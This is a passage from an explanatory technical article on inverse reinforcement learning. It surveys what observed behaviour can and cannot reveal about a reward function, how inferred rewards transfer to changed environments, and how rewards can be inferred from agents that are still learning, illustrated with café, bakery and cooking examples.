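Potential-based shaping doesn't change the differences in value between the actions available in a state, so the best action stays the same. The Boltzmann rule depends only on those differences, so the agent also makes each mistake just as often. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

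### The blocked corridor

At the fork, let the café be worth 1 and the bakery 2, and call the stretch between the fork and the bakery the corridor. Give the corridor a potential of 2 and everything else a potential of 0. Entering the corridor now earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Leaving it one step later costs 2, which cancels the bakery's reward. From the fork, the two options look like this:

left = 1

right = 1.8 + 0.9 × (2 − 2) = 1.8

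These are the same values as before, so we can't tell from the person's walks alone whether they like the bakery, or like the corridor and don't care about the bakery.

Now suppose builders put a barrier across the corridor, so anyone who turns right gets no further that morning. Under the true reward, turning right is worth 0. An observer with the shaped reward still counts 1.8 for entering the corridor and never subtracts the 2, because nobody comes out at the other end. It prefers 1.8 to the café's 1 and sends the person to the barrier every day, with a regret of 1.

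The proof still holds, but only if the path never ends or the potential is zero where it does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of shaping. The corridor was not an end point when the observer learned the reward, but the barrier made it one. In the earlier roadworks example, the AI could recompute the right route only because it already knew that the reward lay in the café and the bakery, not on the way there.

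### What different agents leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible under each of the standard models.

Optimal behaviour reveals the least about the reward. The observer can assign any value to each state, as long as the observed actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short, by any margin. Suppose the fork has a third branch leading to a park, and the person always goes to the bakery. The observer can tell that they prefer the bakery to both alternatives, but not whether they would choose the café or the park if they couldn't go to the bakery. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a world with one state and two actions, there are always two reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

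A Boltzmann-rational person gives more away, because they sometimes turn left or go to the park by mistake, and the more valuable of the two gets more of the mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated what is still missing when the agent follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. Every reward function that fits a policy π has this form:

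reward(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

Here v(s) is the value of state s, and the observer can set it to anything. A world with 20 states and 5 actions in each has 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies 80 independent numbers, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 20 free numbers, one for each state. Behaviour shows how an action compares with the alternatives in the same state, but not how much of its appeal is immediate reward and how much comes from the states it leads to.

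If the reward can depend on how an action turns out, behaviour leaves one more thing undetermined. Suppose the bakery has fresh bread on a random half of mornings, and the person's average reward for going there is 2. They might get 2 either way, 4 from fresh bread and 0 from stale, or 0 from fresh and 4 from stale. They behave the same in all three cases because they can't choose which mornings have fresh bread. Skalse and colleagues call changes that keep this average the same *S′-redistribution*, and they show that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour leave only these changes and potential shaping undetermined.

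The harm from this ambiguity depends on what the inferred reward is used for. The last row of the table covers the kind of evidence that developers collect for RLHF.

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open | Finds the best policy in the same environment? | Ranks all policies there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any reward with the same optimal actions | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
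| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour, β known | Rewards for moves that are impossible in that environment | Yes | Yes |

An AI that takes over the person's morning walk in unchanged streets can therefore ignore the ambiguity. The ranking matters when the AI can't find or carry out the best policy and has to use another. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is common, because practical reinforcement-learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

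Comparisons do so well partly because raters can compare one step with another, or with no step at all, which reveals each step's reward separately. If raters compare only complete runs from the starting point, some potential shaping again goes undetected. The result also depends on the raters' mistakes following the Boltzmann rule. Raters who never erred would reveal only the order of the options, and Skalse and colleagues note that an order isn't enough when outcomes involve chance.

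### When the environment changes

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that a reward could guide action in new situations, and this is where ambiguity about the reward does harm. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose an action taken in some state has different transition probabilities in the new environment. They prove that, for any value, there is a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment.

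Suppose a new oven at the bakery raises the share of mornings with fresh bread from 50% to 60%. A reward of −58 for fresh bread and 62 for stale averages 2 under the old odds, so it fits everything the person did. Under the new odds it averages −10, and an AI using it would keep the person away from the bakery. Other pairs of rewards that average 2 under the old odds could give any other average under the new ones.

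The theorem depends on the freedom to pick values such as −58 and 62, which no sensible algorithm would pick. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a milder conclusion from stricter assumptions. If the reward depends only on the state and action and its size is limited, a reward learned in one environment still works approximately after a small change in the transition probabilities. For a guarantee that covers every possible change, they cite their own earlier proof that the observer must know the reward function up to a constant.

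### Adding facts from outside

Economists who work with dynamic discrete choice met the same problem. Cao and colleagues quote Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model fitted to old decisions will give misleading predictions about a new policy. The classical answer is a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar, which Kang presents as the *anchor-action* assumption. It assumes that the reward for one action in each state is known, as GenPQR does with its reference action.

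In the formula from Cao and colleagues, behaviour leaves one free number per state. One known reward per state is enough to determine the rest, because each gives one equation. At the fork, knowing that stepping into the corridor is worth nothing in itself rules out the explanation that the person likes corridors.

The observer can also consider only rewards that depend on the state, as in the adversarial method. Behaviour in that environment can't show whether such a restriction, or a choice of anchors, is correct. For a firm deciding whether to enter a market, setting the reward for staying out to zero is a reasonable convention. It is harder to name an action whose reward is known in every situation of a person's life.

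### Watching in more than one environment

The observer can correct the mistake that the barrier caused if it watches the person deal with the barrier before it acts for them. With β at 1, a person who knows about the barrier and whose true reward for turning right is 0 will still turn right on 27% of mornings. Under the shaped reward, they would do so on 69%, so the observer can soon tell which of the two rewards fits the person's behaviour.

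Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who sees agents with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Recovery fails if some shaping in the first environment gives the same reward function as a different shaping in the second.

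The second environment can have the same streets but a different discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) covers this case. At the fork, an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5 values the bakery at 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the café, and so turns right half the time. The shaped reward puts its 1.8 on the first step, which is not discounted, so it again predicts a right turn 69% of the time. It is hard to find two people who want the same things and differ only in patience.

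A deadline may be easier to find. When the person has time for only one more step, the bakery is out of reach and only the immediate reward counts, so the last action separates that reward from the later rewards that also influence earlier actions. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour before a deadline determines the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change as the deadline approaches, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the agent must be able to reach the states by sufficiently varied routes. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can stay in its starting state, a deadline one step beyond the time needed to reach the farthest state is enough.

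All these theorems assume that the observer knows each agent's exact policy. When the observer has only a finite record of behaviour, two environments can pass the formal test and still be nearly useless for recovering the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent's true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect, and however tiny it is, the pair satisfies the condition for recovering the reward. But the agent acts almost at random in both environments because its actions barely matter, and the exact opposite of its true reward fits the data nearly as well. In a third environment where actions do matter, a policy based on that opposite reward performs very badly.

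One proposal is to measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they do. Each environment leaves some directions of change in the reward undetermined, and the *principal angles* between the two sets of directions measure how much the sets overlap. A nearly correct fit in both environments guarantees a nearly correct policy in any environment if the angles are large, but guarantees little if they are small.

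### Choosing the environments

An observer that can rearrange the environment can learn much more about an agent's reward than one that waits for the environment to change. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that such changes can remove *experimental*. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, which nothing can remove. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. Adding a few walls lets the observer find out which is true. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, that would make y worth roughly half as much as x.

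If the observer can set every transition probability, the number of experiments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. It first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs, which halves the number of candidates each time. It then uses lotteries to place every other state on the scale between them. At the fork, where the bakery is the best outcome and nothing is the worst, the observer offers the person either the café for certain or a lottery that gives the bakery with probability p and nothing otherwise. If the café has a reward of 1 and the bakery 2, the person switches when p is one half. Ten rounds of halving the range locate that point to within a thousandth, and each round can test all the states at once.

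This procedure needs an agent that chooses perfectly, even between nearly equal options. No number of environments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, a case that Amin and Singh exclude. When the experimenter has less control, for example over only the walls of a maze, they suggest picking the layout that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. In tests on 10 × 10 grids with one reward of 10 and five of 1, the best result from any single maze had an error of more than 5 in at least one square.

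Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement to identify the reward. In their setting, an AI performs a series of tasks for a person. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parallel parking, but the person also has concerns that are unknown to the AI and the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The AI proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than a set tolerance. If the same task keeps recurring, the AI can copy the first demonstration without ever learning the reward.

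Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of rewards that are still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each surprise cuts the ellipsoid through the middle, and the algorithm encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. For d unknown numbers and a tolerance of ε, there can be at most 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε) surprises, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d for any algorithm. The bound limits the number of surprises but not the harm from each one, and even a single surprise in a car may be serious.

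The most recent paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), addresses how to choose among a limited set of environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Its method starts by observing the agent in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much behaviour in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration in the environment where it depends on them most. In tests on sets of 100 random mazes, a version without the initial round learned as much from 20 demonstrations as simply cycling through the mazes did from 100.

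It often picked mazes in which the agent could move freely but could not reach any goal. In such a maze the agent wanders evenly over the open squares, which shows that they are all worth the same to it. This rules out explanations like the one about the corridor.

Villin and colleagues also tested how well the inferred rewards worked in 1,000 environments the observer had never seen. The table gives the worst shortfall after 100 demonstrations from sets of ten environments. In some sets, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while the others included both near-duplicates and outliers.

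| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| IRL, rotating through all ten | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL, choosing actively after an initial rotation | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| IRL, choosing actively from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

The first two rows fit poorly with the usual argument for IRL. When the observer had seen only one environment, its inferred reward did worse in new ones than plain copying. It did better than copying only once the observer had seen several environments. Active choice increased that advantage a little when the environments were evenly varied, and a good deal when they were not. The simulated agents followed the maximum-causal-entropy model exactly, with a β that the observer knew, in worlds small enough to solve without approximation, so the figures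 don't measure the effect of errors in the behavioural model.

The theory behind the method divides the remaining error into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it.

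## What changes when the observed agent is still learning?

The identifiability results concern agents whose policies have settled. When an agent is still learning, its exploration can mislead the observer about its preferences, but changes in its behaviour also provide evidence, some of which a settled agent never provides.

### Exploration mistaken for preference

A newcomer to the town knows nothing about the café or the bakery. For 100 mornings they turn left and right equally often. By then they have made up their mind, and over the next 100 mornings they turn right 95 times. An observer who assumes a fixed policy pools all 200 mornings, which contain 145 right turns and 55 left turns. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule gives these estimates of how much better it is to turn right:

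all 200 mornings: ln(145 / 55) = 0.97

last 100 mornings: ln(95 / 5) = 2.94

If the café is worth 1, the bakery's estimated value is 2.19 from the pooled data and 4.38 from the later data. When roadworks move the bakery to eight steps away, its value from the fork becomes 0.94 by the pooled estimate and 1.89 by the later one, so the observer who pooled the data wrongly takes the person to the café. Watching more newcomers for 200 mornings each would make the pooled estimate more precise without correcting it.

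Options that the agent has never tried cause a worse error. Suppose a third path leads to a park that the newcomer doesn't know about. After 200 mornings without a visit, the observer can be 95% confident that the newcomer takes this path less than 1.5% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the park's reward must then be below −1.9, so the observer wrongly concludes that the newcomer dislikes the park.

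*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes several ways a person can still be learning while being observed. People who demonstrate a task to a robot get better at it as they go. Users of a music service may not know how much they like a genre until they have tried it. Raters who label images or rank behaviour, as in RLHF, may misunderstand the instructions at first.

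Giles and Chan tested an observer that wrongly assumed a Q-learning agent had a settled Boltzmann policy. The agent acted in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. The observer watched 181 runs and, on average, ended up giving the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. The earliest runs misled it most. Inference was similarly poor when the observer treated a settled agent as a learning one. When the observer knew that the agent was learning but assumed the wrong settings for the learning rule, it still inferred the reward well in most cases.

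A common precaution is to let people practise before recording them, and these results support it. But an AI that observes people in everyday life can't wait until they have finished learning, because they keep meeting things that are new to them.

A change in behaviour may also mean that the agent's preferences have changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) handles this case with an algorithm that updates its estimate with a constant step size, so it can track a reward that occasionally jumps. An observer using this algorithm would get the newcomer's later preference roughly right, but it would record a change of taste when the newcomer had only learned what the bakery was like.

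### Change as evidence

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) points out that Russell had already asked in a 1998 abstract whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Giles and Chan give a simple case in which the reward can be determined only during learning. An agent has two buttons. The first usually gives an apple and the second usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. When ε is one half, each button is equally likely to give either fruit. An agent that has finished learning knows this and presses at random, whichever fruit it prefers. A beginner doesn't know this yet, so if it presses the first button, gets an apple and presses the same button again, it probably likes apples, and if it switches, it probably doesn't.

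To use this kind of evidence, Giles and Chan changed the Bayesian method so that the observer simulates a separate learning agent for each candidate reward function:

1. Start every simulated agent with the same initial estimates.
2. Look at the real agent's next run, and make each candidate more or less probable according to how well its simulated agent's policy predicted the actions.
3. Work out the rewards that the run would have earned under each candidate.
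4. Update each simulated agent's estimates with those rewards, and return to step 2.

Observing an agent while it learns can separate reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, a difference that a settled agent's behavior never reveals. In the earlier example, a person may like the bakery, worth 2, or the corridor that leads to it, worth 1.8 on entry. Suppose this person starts with estimates of zero and learns by Q-learning, which updates the estimate for a turn using only the immediate reward and the current estimate for the next state. After one trip to the right, a corridor-lover values the turn at 1.8 and, with β at 1, repeats it with probability 86%. A bakery-lover has learned only that the last step is good, so their estimate for the turn is still zero and they choose at random again.

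The inference depends on the learning rule. Someone who remembers the whole trip and credits the turn with everything that followed would value it at 1.8 in both cases, so the observer would learn nothing from the repeat.

In a small test environment, Giles and Chan built four reward functions that lead to the same settled behaviour. When the agent was still learning and β was 5, the probability of the true reward function approached 1 over 500 runs. But a learning agent is not always more informative. In the 5 × 5 grid, the observer learned more from it when β was 2, but more from the settled agent when β was 10.

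### When an agent gives up on an option

The time an agent takes to abandon an option can reveal how bad the option is. Guo and colleagues showed this for the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with one state and several actions, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average.

Consider an agent that uses *successive elimination*. It tries all the options in rotation and keeps an average of what each has paid. After n tries of each, it treats every average as uncertain by a margin C, and it drops an option once its average is more than 2C below the leader's. In the standard version of the algorithm, with T choices in total, the margin is:

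C = √(2 × ln T / n)

An observer who never sees the rewards can still compute C when the agent drops an option. The agent drops an option when its average reward falls 2C behind the best option's, so 2C estimates how much worse the dropped option is. With 10,000 choices in total, an option dropped after 500 tries is about 0.38 worse than the best, while one dropped after 2,000 tries is about 0.19 worse.

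The error of this estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is about as well as an observer could do by seeing every reward and averaging them. Guo and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate, so an agent that stops exploring sooner necessarily reveals less. With two options, the observer can halve its error only if the agent loses four times as much reward while learning.

This works only if the length of the exploration depends on what the agent finds. Some learners decide in advance to choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to whichever option did best. Their regret per choice still shrinks to zero over time, but an observer can infer from their actions only which option did best, not by how much. If the newcomer had planned from the start to experiment for 100 mornings, the observer would learn nothing from when they stopped.

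The observer also has to know which algorithm the agent uses. If it doesn't know the constants in the margin, it can still compare gaps, for instance by finding that one option falls short by twice as much as another. Guo and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates in simulations, including one that used data on 20 ways of charging a battery. In that simulation, the observer estimated how long batteries would last under each method from the order in which an algorithm tested the methods. People explore less systematically than these algorithms, and often at random. Guo and colleagues leave that case for later work.

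### Comparing one policy with the next

In a bandit problem, an action has no consequences beyond its own reward. In problems where actions do have later consequences, a beginner may avoid a good path because they don't yet know what to do at the end of it.

Suppose the right turn leads to a second fork, where one way goes to the bakery, worth 2, and the other to a dead end, worth nothing. A beginner who chooses at random at both forks reaches the bakery on half of their trips to the right. Turning right is then worth about 0.96 to them, including a small bonus for randomness, which is less than the café's 1. They now improve their policy, with β at 10. At the second fork they go to the bakery almost every time, but at the first they turn left on 59% of mornings, because they valued the right turn under their old random policy. An observer who assumed they had finished learning would estimate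 the bakery's value at 1.07 instead of 2.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, showed how to correct for this. They assume that the agent learns by *soft policy improvement*. It values each action as if it would keep its present policy afterwards, then adopts the Boltzmann policy for those values. If π₁ and π₂ are two successive policies, this reward explains the step between them:

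reward(s, a) = (1/β) × log π₂(a | s) + (γ/β) × (average of KL(π₁, π₂) over the possible next states)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is the same as in ordinary maximum-entropy methods. The second gives an action extra credit if it leads to states where the agent has just changed its behaviour a lot. At the first fork, that credit is 0.84 for turning right, because the beginner's policy at the second fork changed from random to nearly perfect. The recovered reward makes turning right better by 0.80, the true difference between 1.8 and 1.

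Jacq and colleagues proved that the recovered reward equals the true one up to potential shaping. In a small grid world, they gave the observer two exact policies, a random one and the result of improving it once, which scored −19.7 and 0.72. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, which is the best possible score and well above both policies the observer had learned from.

The next experiments gave the observer only samples of behaviour, 1,000 steps from each successive policy, and included agents that learned in other ways. The observer also used the wrong value of β.

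| How the agent learned | Agent's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the agent in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, where the scores varied a good deal between runs. The method also worked on three of four simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is the agent's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.53 on two walking or running robots and 1.54 on a reaching arm. It scored −0.99 on the fourth, a one-legged hopper. The hopper often fell over early in training and stayed down, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded. The successes are less surprising given that the researchers stopped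 observing the agents while they still had room to improve.

### Reading the gradient

Many learning algorithms don't jump to a new policy but adjust it slightly in whichever direction increases reward fastest. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from the size and direction of those adjustments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng did, so an update has this form:

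change in policy parameters = learning rate × (effect of each parameter on each feature total) × reward weights

Everything except the weights is known or can be estimated from behaviour, and least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, gives the weights.

Suppose the person turns right at the fork with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ), where θ is the one number they adjust. They start at θ = 0, choosing at random. A small increase in θ leads to more bakery visits and fewer café visits, which raises the reward by 0.25 × (0.9 × rB − rA) per unit of θ. With the usual rewards of 1 and 2, that is 0.2. If the learning rate is 1, θ moves to 0.2 and the person turns right 55% of the time. An observer who sees this step can divide 0.2 by 0.25 to recover the true difference of 0.8, while the person is still choosing almost at random.

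An observer who believed that the learning rate was 0.5 would infer a difference of 1.6. The learning rate plays the same role here as β, because a fast learner with a weak preference makes the same move as a slow learner with a strong one. Ramponi and colleagues' full algorithm, LOGEL, estimates the learning rates along with the weights, but can then determine the weights only up to a common factor.

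Such small steps are also hard to detect in real behaviour. If the observer sees 100 mornings from each policy, the sampling error in the share of right turns is about five percentage points, as large as the change itself. Ramponi and colleagues prove that more data from each policy reduces the error. In their experiments, many noisy steps also substituted for one precise step.

On a grid with five kinds of area, LOGEL recovered the reward weights for all four types of agent tested. Jacq and colleagues' older method failed on an agent that followed the gradient and needed more observed steps from two of the others. LOGEL also found a good reward for the hopper. But the researchers had given it the two features that the hopper's reward depended on, distance moved and effort spent, while the older method had to learn a reward with a neural network, so part of LOGEL's advantage came from those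 features.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to choose reward features by using a neural network for the reward. The observer has only the agent's trajectories (its states and actions), with no labels showing when the policy changed. It groups consecutive trajectories into bundles, here of 15, and fits one policy to each bundle as if the agent's policy were fixed. It then uses the differences between neighbouring bundles' policies to estimate the agent's updates. Larger bundles give more data for each fit but combine data from different policies.

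The test used an agent that learned over 5,000 runs in a 7 × 7 grid. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the agent's own policy. The first 750 runs were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The result was sensitive to how the observer modeled the agent, and the average fell to 46.9 when the network for the fitted policies had 32 hidden units instead of the agent's 16. Estimates were least certain in the squares that the agent rarely visited.

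The methods for learning agents differ most in what the observer must already know.

| Method | Assumed way of learning | Other knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Giles and Chan | Any specified rule, with known starting estimates | A list of candidate reward functions |
| Guo and colleagues | One of two standard bandit algorithms | The algorithm's settings, to get gaps in absolute units |
| Jacq and colleagues | Soft policy improvement | Discount factor, β, and which behaviour came from which policy |
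| Ramponi and colleagues | Gradient steps, with rates that can be estimated | Features of the reward, and which behaviour came from which policy |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Gradient steps with a known, small learning rate | A full record of states and actions |

Nobody knows a person's learning rule this precisely, so the methods are easier to apply to an artificial agent whose training algorithm is recorded. Even then, the reward that drives the agent's updates may differ from what the agent ends up pursuing.

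### What an observer can guarantee

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can infer if it knows only that the agent is learning successfully. The observer sees the agent's actions but not its rewards. After every step it estimates the reward function, and its errors add up over T steps. A method succeeds if the total error grows more slowly than T, so that the average error shrinks towards zero.

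They define successful learning in two ways:

- A *no-regret* agent has a total regret of at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, the agent loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.
- A *Boltzmann learner* follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, but applies it to its own current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the truth, so their errors also add up to at most some slowly growing f(T).

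The second kind of agent keeps making mistakes even when it knows everything. For example, a person with β = 1 who values the two turns at 1 and 1.8 loses an average of 0.25 per morning. A no-regret agent, by contrast, has to stop making serious mistakes almost entirely.

The paper measures the observer's error in three ways. The *best-response distance* is the reward lost by acting on the observer's estimate. The *KL distance* compares the Boltzmann policy for the estimated reward with the one for the true reward. The *maximum norm* is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action. Each result in the table holds for a single state and, with action values in place of rewards, for many states.

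| Error measure | No-regret agent | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Success guaranteed | Conjectured |
| KL distance | No guarantee possible | Conjectured |
| Maximum norm | No guarantee possible | Success guaranteed |

**Copying the last action.** The guarantee in the first row comes from a very simple observer. Whatever the agent did last, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to all others. Acting on this estimate means repeating the agent's last action, so the observer loses exactly what the agent lost, one step later. Its first guess has nothing to copy and costs at most 1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total is therefore at most:

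1 + f(T)

With many states, the observer copies the agent's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

This meets the formal standard, but it amounts to imitation. The estimate assigns no value to any other option, so it doesn't help when the bakery moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best action may not be very useful in practice, and that people may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

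An agent that takes the same action at every step shows that an observer can't be sure of learning more from a no-regret agent. This agent has no regret if its chosen action is the only one worth anything, or if all actions are equally good. With two actions, it would behave identically whether the rewards were (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). At every step, any estimate must be at least 0.25 away from one of these in the maximum norm, so in the worse case the total error after 1,000 steps is at least 250. A similar argument covers the KL distance.

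The learner that explores for a fixed time and then commits does try the alternatives, but its actions still don't reveal how far apart the options are in value. Guo and colleagues could recover these gaps because their observer knew the agent's algorithm, whereas the observer here knows only that the algorithm works.

**Averaging.** A Boltzmann learner goes on choosing the worse options occasionally. The observer counts how often the agent has taken each action so far and finds the rewards for which the Boltzmann rule would give those frequencies:

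estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log of a's share of choices − average of that log over all actions) + a constant

The constant fixes the overall level. For the newcomer at the fork, this is the same pooled calculation that gave 0.97 instead of 2.94. Pooling is consistent because the early mornings become a smaller and smaller part of the record, but it is slow. If the newcomer keeps turning right 95% of the time, the estimated difference is 2.25 after 1,000 mornings and 2.85 after 10,000 mornings, or more than 27 years.

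The bound on the error has two parts, one from the observer's limited sample of the agent's choices and the other from the agent's own mistaken estimates. If the agent's errors add up to about √T, the second part also grows like √T, while the first grows slightly faster, at about √(T log T), so the limited sample eventually contributes more to the bound than the agent's mistakes do.

### Rare actions and wrong beliefs

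Both parts of the bound are divided by κ, the smallest probability of any action in either the true policy or the record so far. For the newcomer, κ is 0.05, which multiplies the bound by 20. After 10,000 mornings, the bound on the error at a 95% confidence level is still above 2, although the estimated reward of each turn is off by only about 0.05. An action taken once in 1,000 choices would multiply the bound by 1,000. The sum also starts only after the agent has tried every action, since the logarithm of a zero share is minus infinity. That can take a long time when there are many possible actions, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors made before then.

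If true, the two conjectures would remove this weakness. For a single state with |A| actions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total KL distance within a constant multiple of β√(|A|T), a bound with no term for rare actions. The second conjecture is similar but covers many states. They prove that any method that succeeds on the KL distance also succeeds on the best-response distance. The averaging result already gives a weaker guarantee, that acting on the estimates loses at most 2ε if every estimated reward is within ε of the truth. The open questions are how quickly an observer can learn from a Boltzmann learner and whether rare actions must slow the observer down.

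The assumption that the agent's estimates approach the truth is harder to defend for people. A person who gets stale bread on their first visit to a bakery may never go back, and so never correct a false impression. Their settled behaviour then reflects that impression, and an observer who assumes they have learned the truth will adopt it too. In theory, a Boltzmann learner avoids this problem because a fixed β keeps it sampling every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann rule is not itself a model of exploration, so they had to add learning as a separate assumption. They leave random rewards and learners with more human limitations to future work.

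### Wants that people have not discovered

Some learning agents are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film-service user who tries several genres before deciding they enjoy thrillers most. Until the user watches a thriller, their choices can reflect what they expect of thrillers but not how much they would enjoy one.

A 2018 post by steven0461 on the forum LessWrong claims in its title that an agent that learns from human behaviour can't learn the values that humans have yet to learn. Giles and Chan's algorithm shows why this holds for a single person. If two candidate reward functions differ only in the value of the bakery, the two simulated agents receive the same rewards until the person goes there, so their estimates and predicted actions are the same. Until then, observation can't favour one candidate over the other, and the observer's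 belief about the bakery stays at its prior.

The claim is weaker for an observer with other sources of information. The observer could watch other people who have tried the bakery, and expect a person to like it if people with similar tastes did. It could also suggest a visit, as an AI that helps a person while they learn might do. Researchers have studied a version of this as the "assistive bandit". Both methods require someone to have the experience at some point, so they work for bread and films but not for a value that nobody has held yet.

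*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. It argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. An observer could then infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, someone who avoids buying eggs from caged hens probably objects to cruelty, and so would probably object to other cruel practices they have never heard of. An ordinary reward function, which assigns a separate number to each outcome, cannot represent that connection. But for values that have never affected anyone's behaviour, the inference would depend entirely on the observer's theory of how values fit together, and the observer could not use behaviour to check that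 theory.

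## Does IRL find the reward that trained the agent, or what the agent came to want?

Suppose a teenager learns to cook because the family praises every good dinner, and twenty years later lives alone and still cooks most evenings. The praise was the *training reward*, the signal that shaped the behaviour during learning. The cook now pursues an *acquired goal*, perhaps good food or the pleasure of making it. IRL does not require the reward function it infers to match the training reward.

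The cook's choices can sometimes separate the two. Suppose the alternative to cooking is toast. The cook makes a proper dinner on 90% of evenings with company, who always praise it, and on 80% of evenings alone. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule gives these differences in value between dinner and toast:

with company: ln(90 / 10) = 2.20

alone: ln(80 / 20) = 1.39

The dinner itself is worth 1.39 more than toast, and the praise adds 0.81. An observer who had seen only the evenings with company could infer the total of 2.20 but could not divide it between the dinner and the praise, because the two always came together.

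The answer also depends on whether the observer assumes that the cook has finished learning. Another cook, who responds only to praise and has just moved out, also starts at 2.20 but lowers the estimate by a tenth after each unpraised dinner. After three such dinners the estimate is 1.60, and the cook still makes dinner on 83% of evenings. An observer who assumes a settled policy will conclude that this person likes cooking for its own sake, but one who tracks the decline, using the methods for learning agents, could work out that a solitary dinner brings no reward.

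After 20 unpraised dinners, this second cook would cook on only 57% of evenings. Old praise therefore can't explain why someone still cooks on 80% of evenings after many years. Either something else rewards the cooking, such as the taste, or it has become a habit that persists without reward.

### The dopamine evidence

The case for treating people and animals as reinforcement learners rests partly on the brain chemical dopamine. In temporal-difference learning, the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning, an agent adjusts its estimates in proportion to a *reward prediction error*:

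error = reward received + γ × value of the new state − value expected beforehand

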